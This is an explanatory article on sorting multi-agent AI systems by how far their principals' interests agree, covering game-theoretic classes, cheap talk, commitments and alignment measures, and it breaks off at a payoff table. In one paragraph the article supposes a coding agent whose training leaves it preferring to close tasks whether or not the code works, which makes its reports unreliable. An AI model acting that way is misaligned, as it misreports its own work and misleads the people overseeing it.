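# Classifying multi-agent AI by whether the principals' interests agree

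## Principals, agents and the question of whose interests are served

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI systems, called agents, that act in a shared setting where what each one does affects the results of the others. An agent usually acts for a person, group or organisation, which economists call its principal. One way to classify multi-agent systems is by whether the principals want the same, partly different or opposite outcomes. Researchers also sort these systems by structure, meaning which agent does which job and which agents exchange messages, but two systems with the same structure can differ completely in whose interests they serve.

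A software company might run five coding agents on one product. One agent divides the work among the other four, which write code and report back to it. Five manufacturers might buy the same component from one supplier, each through its own purchasing agent. One of these agents collects the others' orders, places them in bulk and passes back the delivery dates. Both systems have one central agent that exchanges messages with four others, so both would get the same architecture label (a category that describes roles, connections or styles of exchange among agents), in this case "centralised".

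Multi-agent systems pose different design problems depending on whether their principals' interests agree. A coding agent that reports a module as finished may be mistaken, but it has no reason to mislead the coordinating agent, since both work for the same company. A purchasing agent may have good reason to mislead a supplier. If components are scarce and the supplier shares them out in proportion to orders, a manufacturer that needs 1,000 will get more of them if its agent asks for 1,500. Both systems have to divide tasks and catch errors, but the designer of the purchasing system also has to find a way to give buyers a reason to report their needs truthfully.

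A diagram of how agents are connected does not show whom each agent works for, and watching the agents may not reveal it either. Agents with a common goal can still distract one another and work at cross purposes. For that reason, Durfee and Rosenschein concluded in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994) that an observer might be unable to tell from behaviour alone whether a system's agents share a goal. The observer would need to look inside the agents or at the process that led to their design.

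The five coding agents form a single-principal system, while the five purchasing agents form a multi-principal system. Counting principals is a useful first step, but it does not establish whether their interests agree. The manufacturers compete for scarce components, yet all five want the supplier to stay in business, and on that point they may be as united as the agents of one company.

### The basic terms

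An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on someone's behalf. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) quotes a classic definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, which describes a computing system that acts flexibly and autonomously in an environment "to meet its design objectives". The definition does not specify whose objectives these are, and a thermostat and a corporate negotiator could both satisfy some version of it.

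The *principal* is the person, group or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The principal of a program that arranges meetings is the person whose diary it keeps. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) warned in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation* that such a program would have to deal with agents acting for other people and for companies.

A *payoff* is a number that records how much a party prefers one outcome to another. If a manufacturer gives a delivery this week a payoff of 4 and a delivery next week a payoff of 3, it prefers the delivery this week. Payoffs need not be sums of money.

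A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. Chess fits the description, and so does ordering components. Suppose that two of the purchasing agents each either order what their company needs or pad the order. Padding wins a larger share of the supply, but it also leads the supplier to raise the price for both. The payoffs might look like this, with the first company's number before the second's:

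| | Second agent orders what is needed | Second agent pads |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent orders what is needed** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First agent pads** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts how John Nash proposed it in 1951 as a general solution concept for games. In the table, the only equilibrium is for both agents to pad. An agent that stopped padding alone would lower its company's payoff from 2 to 1. Other games have several equilibria. If two coding agents must pick the same file format and either of two formats will do, each matching choice is an equilibrium, and the difficulty is choosing the same one.

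The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. Mutual padding is not on the frontier, because both companies would do better at 3 and 3. The frontier does include the lopsided outcomes, 4 and 1 or 1 and 4, so an outcome on it can still be unfair.

In a *social dilemma*, each party gains by acting for itself, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. The padding game is a two-player case, which textbooks call a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing is a case with many players. Each boat gains from a larger catch, but when they all take more, the fish stock collapses.

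The dilemma in the same table depends on whom the agents serve. Suppose one company owns both factories and cares only about their combined result. Each agent now tries to maximize the sum of the two numbers, which is 6 if both order what is needed, 5 if one pads its order and 4 if both do. Ordering what is needed is now better whatever the other agent does, so the dilemma disappears even though the actions, the supplier and the channel between the agents are unchanged.

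### Where the classification comes from

The usual division of games by the players' interests comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Game theorists at that time distinguished zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, from all other games. In a later edition of the book, Schelling (1980) objects that this division lacks symmetry because it singles out pure conflict but overlooks the opposite extreme, in which the players rank all outcomes identically and win or lose together. Strikes, price wars, traffic jams and threats of war fall between the two extremes, since the parties have something to fight over but also depend on each other. Schelling settled on the name "mixed-motive" for these games. The term refers to each player's ambivalent relation to the other, not to confusion about one's own preferences.

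His illustration changes only the payoffs. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. In the first version, Moriarty wins a prize if they get off at the same station, and Holmes wins it if they do not. In the second, both win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. In the third, both still need to meet, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another. A description of the trains and the lack of contact would fit all three versions.

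Schelling also describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz that comes closer still to the five-agent contrast. Two teams of three people played a zero-sum game. Teammates could talk only by telephone, and all six telephones shared a single line, so everyone could hear everyone else. The rules forbade codes arranged in advance. A diagram of the line would show six identical connections, although each player had two partners and three adversaries.

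Computer scientists took up the question later. Early work on distributed artificial intelligence, which studied how several programs could solve problems together, mostly assumed a shared goal. In the Contract Net protocol, for example, an agent announces a task, the others bid with honest estimates of how well they would do it, and the best bidder gets the job. The agents bid without considering what they would gain from helping. This makes sense when one laboratory has built all the programs, but it can still fail. Durfee and Rosenschein point out that an important task can go unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with work that others could have done.

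In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called this the benevolent agent assumption and argued that it severely limited what the field's results could apply to. Their counterexamples remain relevant. An automated secretary has to represent its owner's wishes while settling a schedule with someone else's secretary. Autonomous vehicles from two allied armies meet with different goals, and even enemy vehicles may both prefer to avoid a fight for the moment. Rosenschein and Genesereth added that negotiation might also help agents that share an overall goal, such as robots building a space station, whose separate tasks will still clash in small ways when fuel runs low or objects drift.

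The proposed method lets agents make binding promises. Each agent submits a list of the joint moves it is willing to accept. If any joint moves appear on every list, a fair arbiter picks one of them, and all the agents must carry it out. Otherwise, each agent falls back on its own move. In the padding game, suppose each agent lists the outcomes that are better for its company than mutual padding. The first lists "both order what is needed" and "only I pad", and the second does the same from its own side. The only outcome on both lists is that both order what is needed, so the agents escape the dilemma. The companies' interests are as mixed as before, but neither agent can go back on its word. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and a purchasing agent in an ordinary market may have no such arbiter.

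Rosenschein later wrote, on a Hebrew University page about this research, that he and his colleagues coined the term "benevolent agents" for earlier systems whose agents were assumed to share a common interest. He also wrote that theirs was the first AI research to analyse interactions among agents with game theory. The claim to priority is his own, but the 1985 paper does name the assumption and include payoff matrices.

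For some years the field used "distributed problem solving" for agents that worked on a common problem and "multi-agent systems" for agents that each pursued their own benefit. By 1994 most researchers no longer made this distinction. Durfee and Rosenschein wanted to restore it but found it hard to draw. They considered a program in which agents represent the two sides of a labour dispute. Both agents want to reach a contract, but they rank the possible contracts very differently. Whether they have a common goal depends on how finely one describes the goal, and Durfee and Rosenschein saw no clear point at which a system passes from one class to the other. They also considered using the two names for research agendas, meaning the kinds of question an investigator chooses to ask, instead of for classes of system.

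If there is no sharp line, one can use a scale instead. In *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, Kraus (1997) characterised multi-agent tasks along five dimensions. The first ranges from agents that work toward the same goal to agents that try to maximise their own benefit, with self-motivated agents that join forces in between. The other four are the rules and protocols available, the number of agents, whether people are among them, and the costs of communication and computation. Kraus's main example, a forerunner of the one that opens this section, is a group of enterprises that trade over the web through buying and selling agents. Two agents of the same enterprise work together to increase its profits, while agents of different enterprises each serve their own side, though both may benefit from cooperation. These two kinds of encounter hardly differ on the other four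 dimensions. In both, the agents are automated, few in number and able to communicate, and their designers can agree on rules in advance. Kraus nevertheless held that the two call for different techniques, and recommended game theory for agents that pursue their own benefit.

Kraus called the first dimension the "level of cooperation among the agents". *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) paraphrased this as "degree of common interest", which is now the common phrase. The paraphrase is better because cooperation is something agents do, whereas common interest is a fact about what they want, and agents with identical interests can still fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) bases its risk taxonomy on the same idea, deriving kinds of failure from the agents' objectives.

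Some people who now build agents from language models don't consider this history. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) worry that the rapid growth of such systems encourages a shallow understanding of principles that the older field took decades to establish. Botti similarly complains that old ideas are being given new names. In his summary of the older field, he treats the distinction between benevolent and self-interested agents as standard.

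### Two senses of alignment

In writing on AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to the relation between an AI system and the people it is supposed to serve, while in writing on games it often refers to the relation between the players. A classification by principals' interests needs both ideas and must keep them separate.

*Alignment of interests* is the degree to which the principals' payoffs rise and fall together. It is high for two companies that both gain when a shared port reopens, and low for two that both want the last shipment. *Agent-principal alignment* is the degree to which an agent's preferences match those of its own principal. Dafoe and colleagues draw a related contrast between "horizontal" coordination problems, which involve several principals whose preferences all count, and "vertical" ones, where the task is to make an agent serve a clear principal.

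*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) illustrates the two relations with a pair of self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger and able to take either the motorway or the beach road. The cars value the motorway at 6 and the beach road at 2. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces the value for each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If a passenger would rather see the sea and the car takes the motorway anyway, agent-principal alignment has failed. If a car takes the wrong road because it cannot calculate the best route, it lacks capability, though its preferences may match the passenger's.

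Now suppose that both passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. Each car does better on the motorway, which yields 3 rather than 2 if the other car also takes it, and 6 rather than 0 if the other car does not. Both cars therefore take it, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different routes, the average would be 4, but one passenger would get 6 and the other only 2. Aligning each car more closely with its passenger cannot help, because their preferences already match. Sourbut and colleagues show that the loss to the principals in such games can be arbitrarily large even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and responds to the others as well as possible.

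Conversely, an agent's reports can be unreliable even when no principals' interests conflict. Suppose training has left one of the five coding agents with a preference for closing as many tasks as it can, whether or not the code works. Its reports to the agent in the middle are then no more reliable than a padded order for components. Yet all five agents work for one company, so there is no other principal whose interests could conflict with the company's.

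## Common, mixed and opposed interests

Dafoe and colleagues define Schelling's three classes by how the other parties' payoffs change when one party's payoff rises. Under pure common interest, the others' payoffs always rise too. Under opposed interests, which they call pure conflicting interest, the other party's payoff always falls. All other situations are mixed-motive.

These definitions depend only on how each party ranks the outcomes. Game theorists often define the two extremes more strictly, using numerical payoffs. *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) calls a two-player game common-interest if both players get the same payoff in every outcome, and zero-sum if their payoffs always add up to zero.

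Two parties can rank the outcomes in opposite orders without being in a zero-sum game. Suppose two manufacturers want the last shipment of a component. The whole shipment is worth 10 to either company, and getting none is worth 0. Half a shipment is too little for a full production run, so it is worth only 4. The companies rank these three outcomes in exactly reverse order, yet both would rather toss a coin for the whole shipment, which is worth 5 on average to each, than split it. In a zero-sum game, the two players could never both gain from such a deal.

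Researchers who train learning agents have their own names for the classes:

| Relation of interests | Usual name in game theory | Usual name in work on learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Common interest | Common-interest or common-payoff game | Team game, cooperative setting |
| Mixed motive | General-sum game | Mixed setting |
| Opposed interests | Zero-sum game | Competitive setting |

The names used for these three categories do not match them exactly. "General-sum" strictly means that the payoffs need not add up to any fixed number, so it also covers common and opposed interests, though many writers use it for mixed interests. In game theory, a "cooperative game" is usually one in which the players can make binding agreements, whatever their interests. "Competitive" can also be broader than "opposed". *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026)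 applies it to any agents with conflicting objectives, and one of its examples is a set of test games that includes negotiation, where both sides can gain from a deal.

### How many games fall into each class

The smallest interesting case has two players with two actions each, and so four outcomes. If neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes, each can rank them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. The order in which a player's actions are listed doesn't change the game. Since that order can be swapped for the first player, the second, both or neither, each game appears four times among the 576 pairs, which leaves 144 different games.

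Each of the first player's 24 possible rankings has one identical ranking for the second player, so only 24 of the 576 pairs match, which makes 6 games. Each ranking also has one exact reverse, which gives another 6 games. The remaining 132 games, or 92%, are mixed.

*Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) also gives the totals of 576 and 144, and a total of 78 if two games count as the same when the players merely trade places. Böörs and colleagues describe how Robinson and Goforth, who made the best-known map of these games, reached 144 by a different method. They started from one game and repeatedly swapped two neighbouring ranks in one player's ranking, for instance its best and second-best outcomes, until no new games appeared. A single such swap turns any game with identical or reversed rankings into a mixed one.

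Some authors use "no conflict" in a broader sense than common interest. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) applies it to the 21 of the 78 games in which both players have the same favourite outcome, even if they rank the other outcomes differently. In the larger count of 144 games, 36 fit this definition, six times as many as have identical rankings.

Players who prefer the same outcome can still fail to reach it. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give each hunter a payoff of 1 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting hare and −1.2 for hunting the stag alone. A hunter should therefore hunt the stag only if the chance that the other will do so exceeds about 55%.

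The count leaves out games with ties, such as the one in which the coding agents must pick the same file format but do not care which. It also gives every game the same weight, so it does not show how often each kind arises in practice. Dafoe and colleagues believe that opposed interests are rare in the real world too, but they offer no measurement.

### Three or more parties, and teams

Three parties cannot all have opposed interests unless some of them are indifferent. Suppose company A prefers outcome X to outcome Y. If B's interests are opposed to A's, B prefers Y. If C's interests are also opposed to A's, C prefers Y too, so B and C agree. For all three to be opposed, at least one must be indifferent between X and Y, and the same holds for every other pair of outcomes.

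Dafoe and colleagues point out that one can build such a game from separate two-player contests. This works only if no player can interfere in a contest between others, because otherwise one of the two contestants could gain from a third player's help.

Interests in a zero-sum game with more than two players are not purely opposed. The chips at a poker table add up to a fixed total, but two players who secretly share information can both gain at the expense of the rest.

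When teams compete, the classification depends on which parties one compares. In the video game Capture the Flag, members of a team win or lose together, while the two teams have opposed interests. The six people on Schelling's shared telephone line were in the same position. If each team works for a single principal, the two principals have opposed interests, even though most messages may pass between teammates. Calling the whole system "cooperative" or "competitive" describes only some of its relationships.

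### Whether messages are believable

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it does not directly reduce the sender's payoff, does not bind the sender, and the message cannot be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that such talk will lead people to efficient outcomes and the view that nobody will believe it, and complain that economists sometimes assume one and sometimes the other.

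The sceptics are right when interests are opposed. A message that would help the sender by changing what the receiver does would hurt the receiver, so the receiver does better to ignore it.

Under common interest, honest messages help both sides. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, complete honesty is an equilibrium exactly when, in every situation, the sender likes the receiver's response to the truth at least as much as its response to any lie. Parties with the same payoffs always meet this condition, because the receiver's best response is also best for the sender. But there is always another equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, sends nonsense. Delay can also limit communication between parties with the same goal. A message between NASA's headquarters and its Perseverance rover on Mars takes between 3 and 23 minutes,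 so the rover has to navigate on its own.

In mixed-motive situations, a message may be believable only if it is vague. Suppose a supplier has plenty of stock and wants to ship exactly as many parts as a manufacturer will use. The manufacturer will use 1,000, 2,000 or 6,000 parts, and only it knows which. It also wants a reserve of 1,000, and each side is less satisfied the further the shipment is from its target.

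The supplier can trust an order of "small" or "large" but not an exact figure, since a manufacturer that needs 1,000 parts would ask for 2,000 to get the reserve it wants. If the supplier ships 1,500 parts for a small order and 6,000 for a large one, a manufacturer that needs 1,000 or 2,000 is better off saying "small", and one that needs 6,000 is better off saying "large". But if the manufacturer wanted a reserve of 5,000, it would say "large" whatever it needed, and the supplier would learn nothing. Dafoe and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel for the general pattern that cheap talk works better as preferences get closer.

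Cheap talk also fails if every sender wants the same response. In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) gives the example of a labour market where able and less able applicants both want the job, so the employer learns nothing from a bare claim to be able. The purchasing agents from the previous section have the same problem when components are scarce, because each wants as many parts as it can get. A costly action may then convey information that talk cannot. For example, a supplier could ask for a non-refundable deposit on each part, which a manufacturer would be less willing to pay for parts it did not need.

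Conflicting interests also limit how well messages about plans work. Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talking beforehand helped them avoid entering together, but it could not coordinate them completely if there was even a small conflict over who should enter.

### Guarantees and competing solutions

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can guarantee a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. *Review of Strategic Situations*, a set of example games for teaching, includes one with the payoffs below. The numbers are the first player's gains and the second player's losses.

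| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses top** | 3 | 2 |
| **First player chooses bottom** | 1 | 4 |

A first player who always chooses top is guaranteed only 2, and one who always chooses bottom is guaranteed only 1. If the first player instead chooses at random, with a three-in-four chance of top, the average gain is 2.5 whether the second player chooses left or right. The second player can hold the first to that average by choosing left or right at random with equal probability. Neither can do better against a competent opponent, so each can play well without predicting what the other will do.

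This is the *minimax* solution, which coincides with the Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds it efficiently.

Players can also work out what they can guarantee themselves in other classes, but it may be far less than they could get. In the padding game, a purchasing agent that pads its order guarantees its company at least 2, but each company would get 3 if neither agent padded. Two coding agents that each pick one of two file formats at random will match half the time, but a simple convention would let them match every time.

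Players with opposed interests also do not need to agree on which equilibrium to play. If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and each player can take its strategy from any of them. The coding agents choosing a file format do need to agree, because otherwise they could pick different formats.

According to *TMGBench* (2024), which describes a test of strategic reasoning in language models, 108 of the 144 games have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. These figures leave out equilibria in which the players choose at random. One can work out the split by class by checking the twelve games at the two extremes:

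| | No equilibrium | One | Two | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical rankings** | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Mixed** | 16 | 100 | 16 | 132 |
| **Reversed rankings** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

If two players rank the outcomes identically, they always have at least one pure-strategy equilibrium, because neither wants to leave the outcome both like best. There may be two such equilibria, in which case the players have to find the better one. If their rankings are reversed, there is never more than one, and when there is none the players have to randomise.

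### Threats and commitments

The ability to bind itself in advance helps a party most in mixed-motive situations. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Dafoe and colleagues give each driver a payoff of 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel can expect 1.5, because the other driver now gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight. But both drivers have a reason to lock the wheel, and if both do, they crash.

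The padding game needs a different kind of commitment. If one company binds itself to order what it needs, the other will pad its order and take 4, leaving the first with 1. But if the first company binds itself to order what it needs if and only if the other does the same, the second gets 3 by ordering honestly and 2 by padding, so it orders honestly. Conditional commitments like this are more powerful but usually harder to make, because a party has to bind itself to behaviour that depends on what others do. Rosenschein and Genesereth's arbiter was one way to arrange such a commitment.

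Commitment is of little use when interests are opposed. In the zero-sum game above, a first player who commits to top gets 2 and one who commits to bottom gets 1, both less than the 2.5 available by choosing unpredictably. Threats don't help either, because a player already has reason to do anything that would hurt the opponent. Parties with common interests have no use for threats and no reason to break a promise, but an early, irreversible choice can still help because the others then know what to match.

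### What researchers have studied

Many of the best-known successes of multi-agent AI have come in games of pure opposition, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure this emphasis through citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to guess whether a multi-agent paper dealt with common, mixed or conflicting interests, then compared how often different fields cited each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

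Keywords are a rough guide to what a paper is about, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. Even in machine learning, most of the citations went elsewhere, so the figures support only a claim about relative emphasis. They also date from 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues already saw the field turning towards cooperative games such as Hanabi and mixed-motive games such as Diplomacy. The convenience of the minimax solution may explain the earlier emphasis. Researchers later used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for poker, to improve performance in mixed-motive games.

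### Is the middle class too broad?

The mixed-motive class is broad, covering 132 of 144 games, and Hao and colleagues describe most realistic multi-agent environments as a blend of cooperation and competition. A designer who knows that a system is mixed-motive should not take honest reports for granted or expect a minimax strategy to secure the best available result. But identifying the problem to solve requires subdividing the class.

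One way is to look at the equilibria, again leaving out random choices. Counting the rankings that fit each description divides the 132 games as follows:

| Kind of mixed-motive game | Games |
|---|---|
| One equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for both | 93 |
| No equilibrium | 16 |
| Two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one (bargaining) | 9 |
| Two equilibria, and both players prefer the same one (assurance) | 7 |
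| One equilibrium, and another outcome is better for both (social dilemma) | 7 |

In most mixed-motive games, players who each follow their own interests reach the Pareto frontier, though the result may favour one of them. Chicken is a bargaining game and the Stag Hunt is an assurance game. The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the seven social dilemmas in which each player would gain by abandoning the better outcome, since in the other six only one player would.

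Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the three famous games by players' motive for not cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, the motive is fear that the other player will not cooperate. In Chicken, it is greed for a higher payoff, and in the prisoner's dilemma, it is both. He calls all three games social dilemmas, using the term more broadly than the table does.

Baumann also ran simulations in which a planning program gave two learning agents extra rewards and penalties to encourage cooperation. After 4,000 rounds of training, he switched the planner off and trained the agents for another 4,000. Cooperation lasted in some games but needed continued intervention in others. This is consistent with mutual cooperation being an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt but not of the prisoner's dilemma.

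A designer can also turn one kind of game into another. Bruns (2018) describes how changing the ranking of outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and then into a game he calls Concord, in which each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. Suppose the supplier can detect a padded order only by comparing it with an honest one, and imposes a penalty worth 1.5. A company that pads alone now gets 2.5 instead of 4. Mutual honesty is now an equilibrium, but mutual padding is still one too, as in the Stag Hunt. If the supplier can detect and penalise all padding, each company gets only 0.5 when both pad, and does better by ordering honestly whatever the other does. Bruns calls Concord fully aligned, but it is still a mixed-motive game by the strict definition because, of the two outcomes in which only one company pads, each company prefers the one in which it does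 the padding.

*Archetypal games generate diverse models*, which applies these games to environmental governance, warns that penalties may be counterproductive in coordination problems, where the players may lack shared expectations or trust.

Böörs and colleagues subdivide games by the strength of their common and conflicting interests. Any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game, in which each player gets the average of the two original payoffs, and a zero-sum game, in which each player gets the difference between their original payoff and that average. In the padding game, an agent that pads lowers the average payoff by 0.5 but shifts 1.5 from the other company to its own, for a net gain of 1. Böörs and colleagues divide symmetric two-action games into 24 classes by comparing the directions and sizes of such effects. They found preliminary support for this division in computer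 simulations, though they accept that the weight of such evidence is debatable.

Hao and colleagues give a formula for varying the balance. An agent's payoff is a mixture of its private payoff, with weight α, and a payoff it shares with the others, with weight 1 − α. If the shared payoff in the padding game is the average of the two companies' payoffs, padding changes an agent's payoff by 1.5α − 0.5, so it benefits the agent only if α is above one third. Below one third the dilemma disappears, but the game remains mixed-motive until α reaches zero.

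## Measuring how far interests agree

Most games are mixed-motive, so the name of the class says little about how strongly the parties' interests conflict. Several measures express this as a number, but they can disagree because they measure different things. The two-route game of Sourbut and colleagues, in the version where each passenger has the same payoffs as the car, is simple enough to work through by hand:

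| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both cars to take the motorway. The worst outcome for both passengers is that both cars take the beach road, but each would most like their own car to have the motorway to itself.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by comparison, the players might each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

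### Correlation of payoffs

The correlation of two parties' payoffs is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely the payoffs rise and fall together across the outcomes. To calculate it, start with how far each payoff lies from that party's average, which is 2.75 for both passengers:

| Outcome | First passenger | Second passenger | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the motorway | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
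| Only the first on the motorway | 3.25 | −0.75 | −2.4375 |
| Only the second on the motorway | −0.75 | 3.25 | −2.4375 |
| Both on the beach road | −2.75 | −2.75 | 7.5625 |

The products add up to 2.75. The squared deviations add up to 18.75 for each passenger, so the correlation is 2.75 divided by 18.75, or about 0.15. (If the two sums of squares differ, the divisor is the square root of their product.) The same calculation gives about −0.69 for the prisoner's dilemma and −0.8 for the padding game.

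A correlation of 1 means that the parties have the same preferences, even over gambles, and −1 means that their preferences are exactly opposite. Correlation is a stricter standard than comparing rankings. The two manufacturers who wanted the last shipment ranked the three outcomes in opposite orders, but the correlation of their payoffs is −0.97 because both would rather toss a coin than split the shipment.

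The correlation depends heavily on which outcomes one includes. Sensible drivers would never both take the beach road, but if one leaves that outcome out, the correlation falls from 0.15 to −0.85, because the passengers agreed mainly that it was the worst outcome. Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only the equilibria when measuring alignment, but decided to give every outcome some weight. They argued that how a game turns out does not change how far the players' preferences agree.

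Even then, the weights are partly arbitrary. Suppose the beach road has two identical lanes and we list them as separate options for the first car. Outcomes with that car on the beach road now count twice, and the correlation rises to 0.27, even though nothing has changed for either passenger.

Correlation also ignores which choices lead to which outcomes. The game below has the same four pairs of payoffs as the padding game, and so the same correlation of −0.8:

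| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses top** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **First player chooses bottom** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |

The second player does better by playing left whatever the first does, and the first player's best response to left is top. Each therefore gets 3, the outcome that the purchasing agents could not sustain. Correlation is a reasonable measure of how far the principals' interests agree, but it is not enough on its own to predict whether their agents will end up in a dilemma.

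### Shared and opposed parts

The division of a game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part offers more detail. In the two-route game it looks like this:

| Outcome | Shared part, for each passenger | Opposed part, first and second passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the motorway | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first on the motorway | 4 | 2, −2 |
| Only the second on the motorway | 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both on the beach road | 0 | 0, 0 |

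The passengers share an interest in taking different roads but have opposed interests in who gets the motorway. Adding up squared deviations from the average again gives 10.75 for the shared part and 8 for the opposed part. The shared part therefore accounts for 57% of the variation, compared with 15% in the prisoner's dilemma.

When both parties' payoffs vary equally, as they do here, these percentages give the same information as the correlation. The shared percentage minus the opposed percentage is about 15%, which matches the correlation of 0.15.

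Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai used the same division to propose the coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), a settlement for two parties who can make binding agreements and pay each other. *Decomposition of Games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a new solution concept. Each party receives the highest payoff in the shared part, plus whatever it can guarantee itself in the opposed part. In the two-route game, the highest shared payoff is 4. In the opposed part, each car does best to take the motorway, which gives both 0. The coco value is therefore 4 for each passenger. They reach it if the cars take different roads and the passenger on the motorway pays 2 to the other passenger.

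The coco value is a proposed way to divide the gains, so it does not measure agreement directly. But it shows how the opposed part can affect a settlement even when the parties cooperate fully, because a party with a stronger position in that part receives more.

### What the parties lose by acting separately

Other measures compare what the parties get with what they could have had. In the two-route game, the average payoff is 3 in equilibrium and 4 if the cars take different roads. It would be 6 if both passengers could have their favourite outcome at once, a value that Sourbut and colleagues call the ideal welfare.

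The gap between 4, the best available average, and 6, the ideal average, comes from conflicting interests, and no plan for the cars could close it. The gap between 3 and 4 arises because each car chooses for its own passenger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between the best available average and the ideal one disappears when all players have identical preferences. It also disappears in the Stag Hunt, where the hunters have the same favourite outcome but rank some of the others differently.

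The *price of anarchy*, the usual measure of the total payoff lost in equilibrium, is the highest total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. It is 8/6, or 4/3, in the two-route game and 6/2, or 3, in the prisoner's dilemma.

The price of anarchy can be high when interests agree and low when they conflict. Suppose two coding agents each get 10 if they both choose a good file format, 1 if they both choose a poor one and 0 if their choices differ. Their interests are identical, but both choosing the poor format is an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 10. If two companies compete for shares of a fixed sum, their interests are opposed, but the total is the same however they play, so the price of anarchy is 1, the best possible score.

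The price of anarchy also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the two-route game changes nobody's preferences but reduces the ratio from 4/3 to 28/26, or about 1.08.

Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer's *selfishness level* avoids this problem. Suppose each player cares about its own payoff plus some multiple of the total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest multiple for which some outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium.

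In the two-route game, the total is highest, at 8, when the cars take different roads. The passenger on the beach road then gets 2. If that car switched to the motorway, its passenger would get 3 but the total would fall to 6. When α times the total is added to each car's payoff, the car stays on the beach road if 2 + 8α is at least 3 + 6α, so α must be at least 0.5. The other car has no reason to switch, so the selfishness level is 0.5. The level is 1 in the padding game and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

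The padding game's value of 1 is equivalent to the one-third threshold in Hao and colleagues' formula, which uses the average of the two payoffs instead of their total.

Richard Willis and co-authors express a similar idea as a *self-interest level*. This is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, passing on the rest, and still have an interest in acting for the group. In the two-route game, each passenger could keep three quarters. The passenger on the beach road would then get three quarters of their own reward of 2 and one quarter of the other passenger's 6, for a total of 3, the same as if both cars took the motorway. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep only 60%.

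Willis and co-authors have also applied the idea to environments in which agents learn over many steps. These environments have no small payoff table to solve, so researchers have to train agents with different degrees of sharing and observe when their behaviour changes.

The selfishness level is not very informative when interests are opposed. In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so caring about the total doesn't change any player's incentives. The level is therefore zero if the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, and infinite otherwise.

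### Separating incentives from payoffs

A game theorist who wants to predict behaviour may care less about payoffs than about incentives, meaning how much each player would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, argue that the division into shared and opposed parts does not separate these incentives well. Their counterexample is the following game:

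| | Second player chooses a | Second player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses x** | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **First player chooses y** | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |

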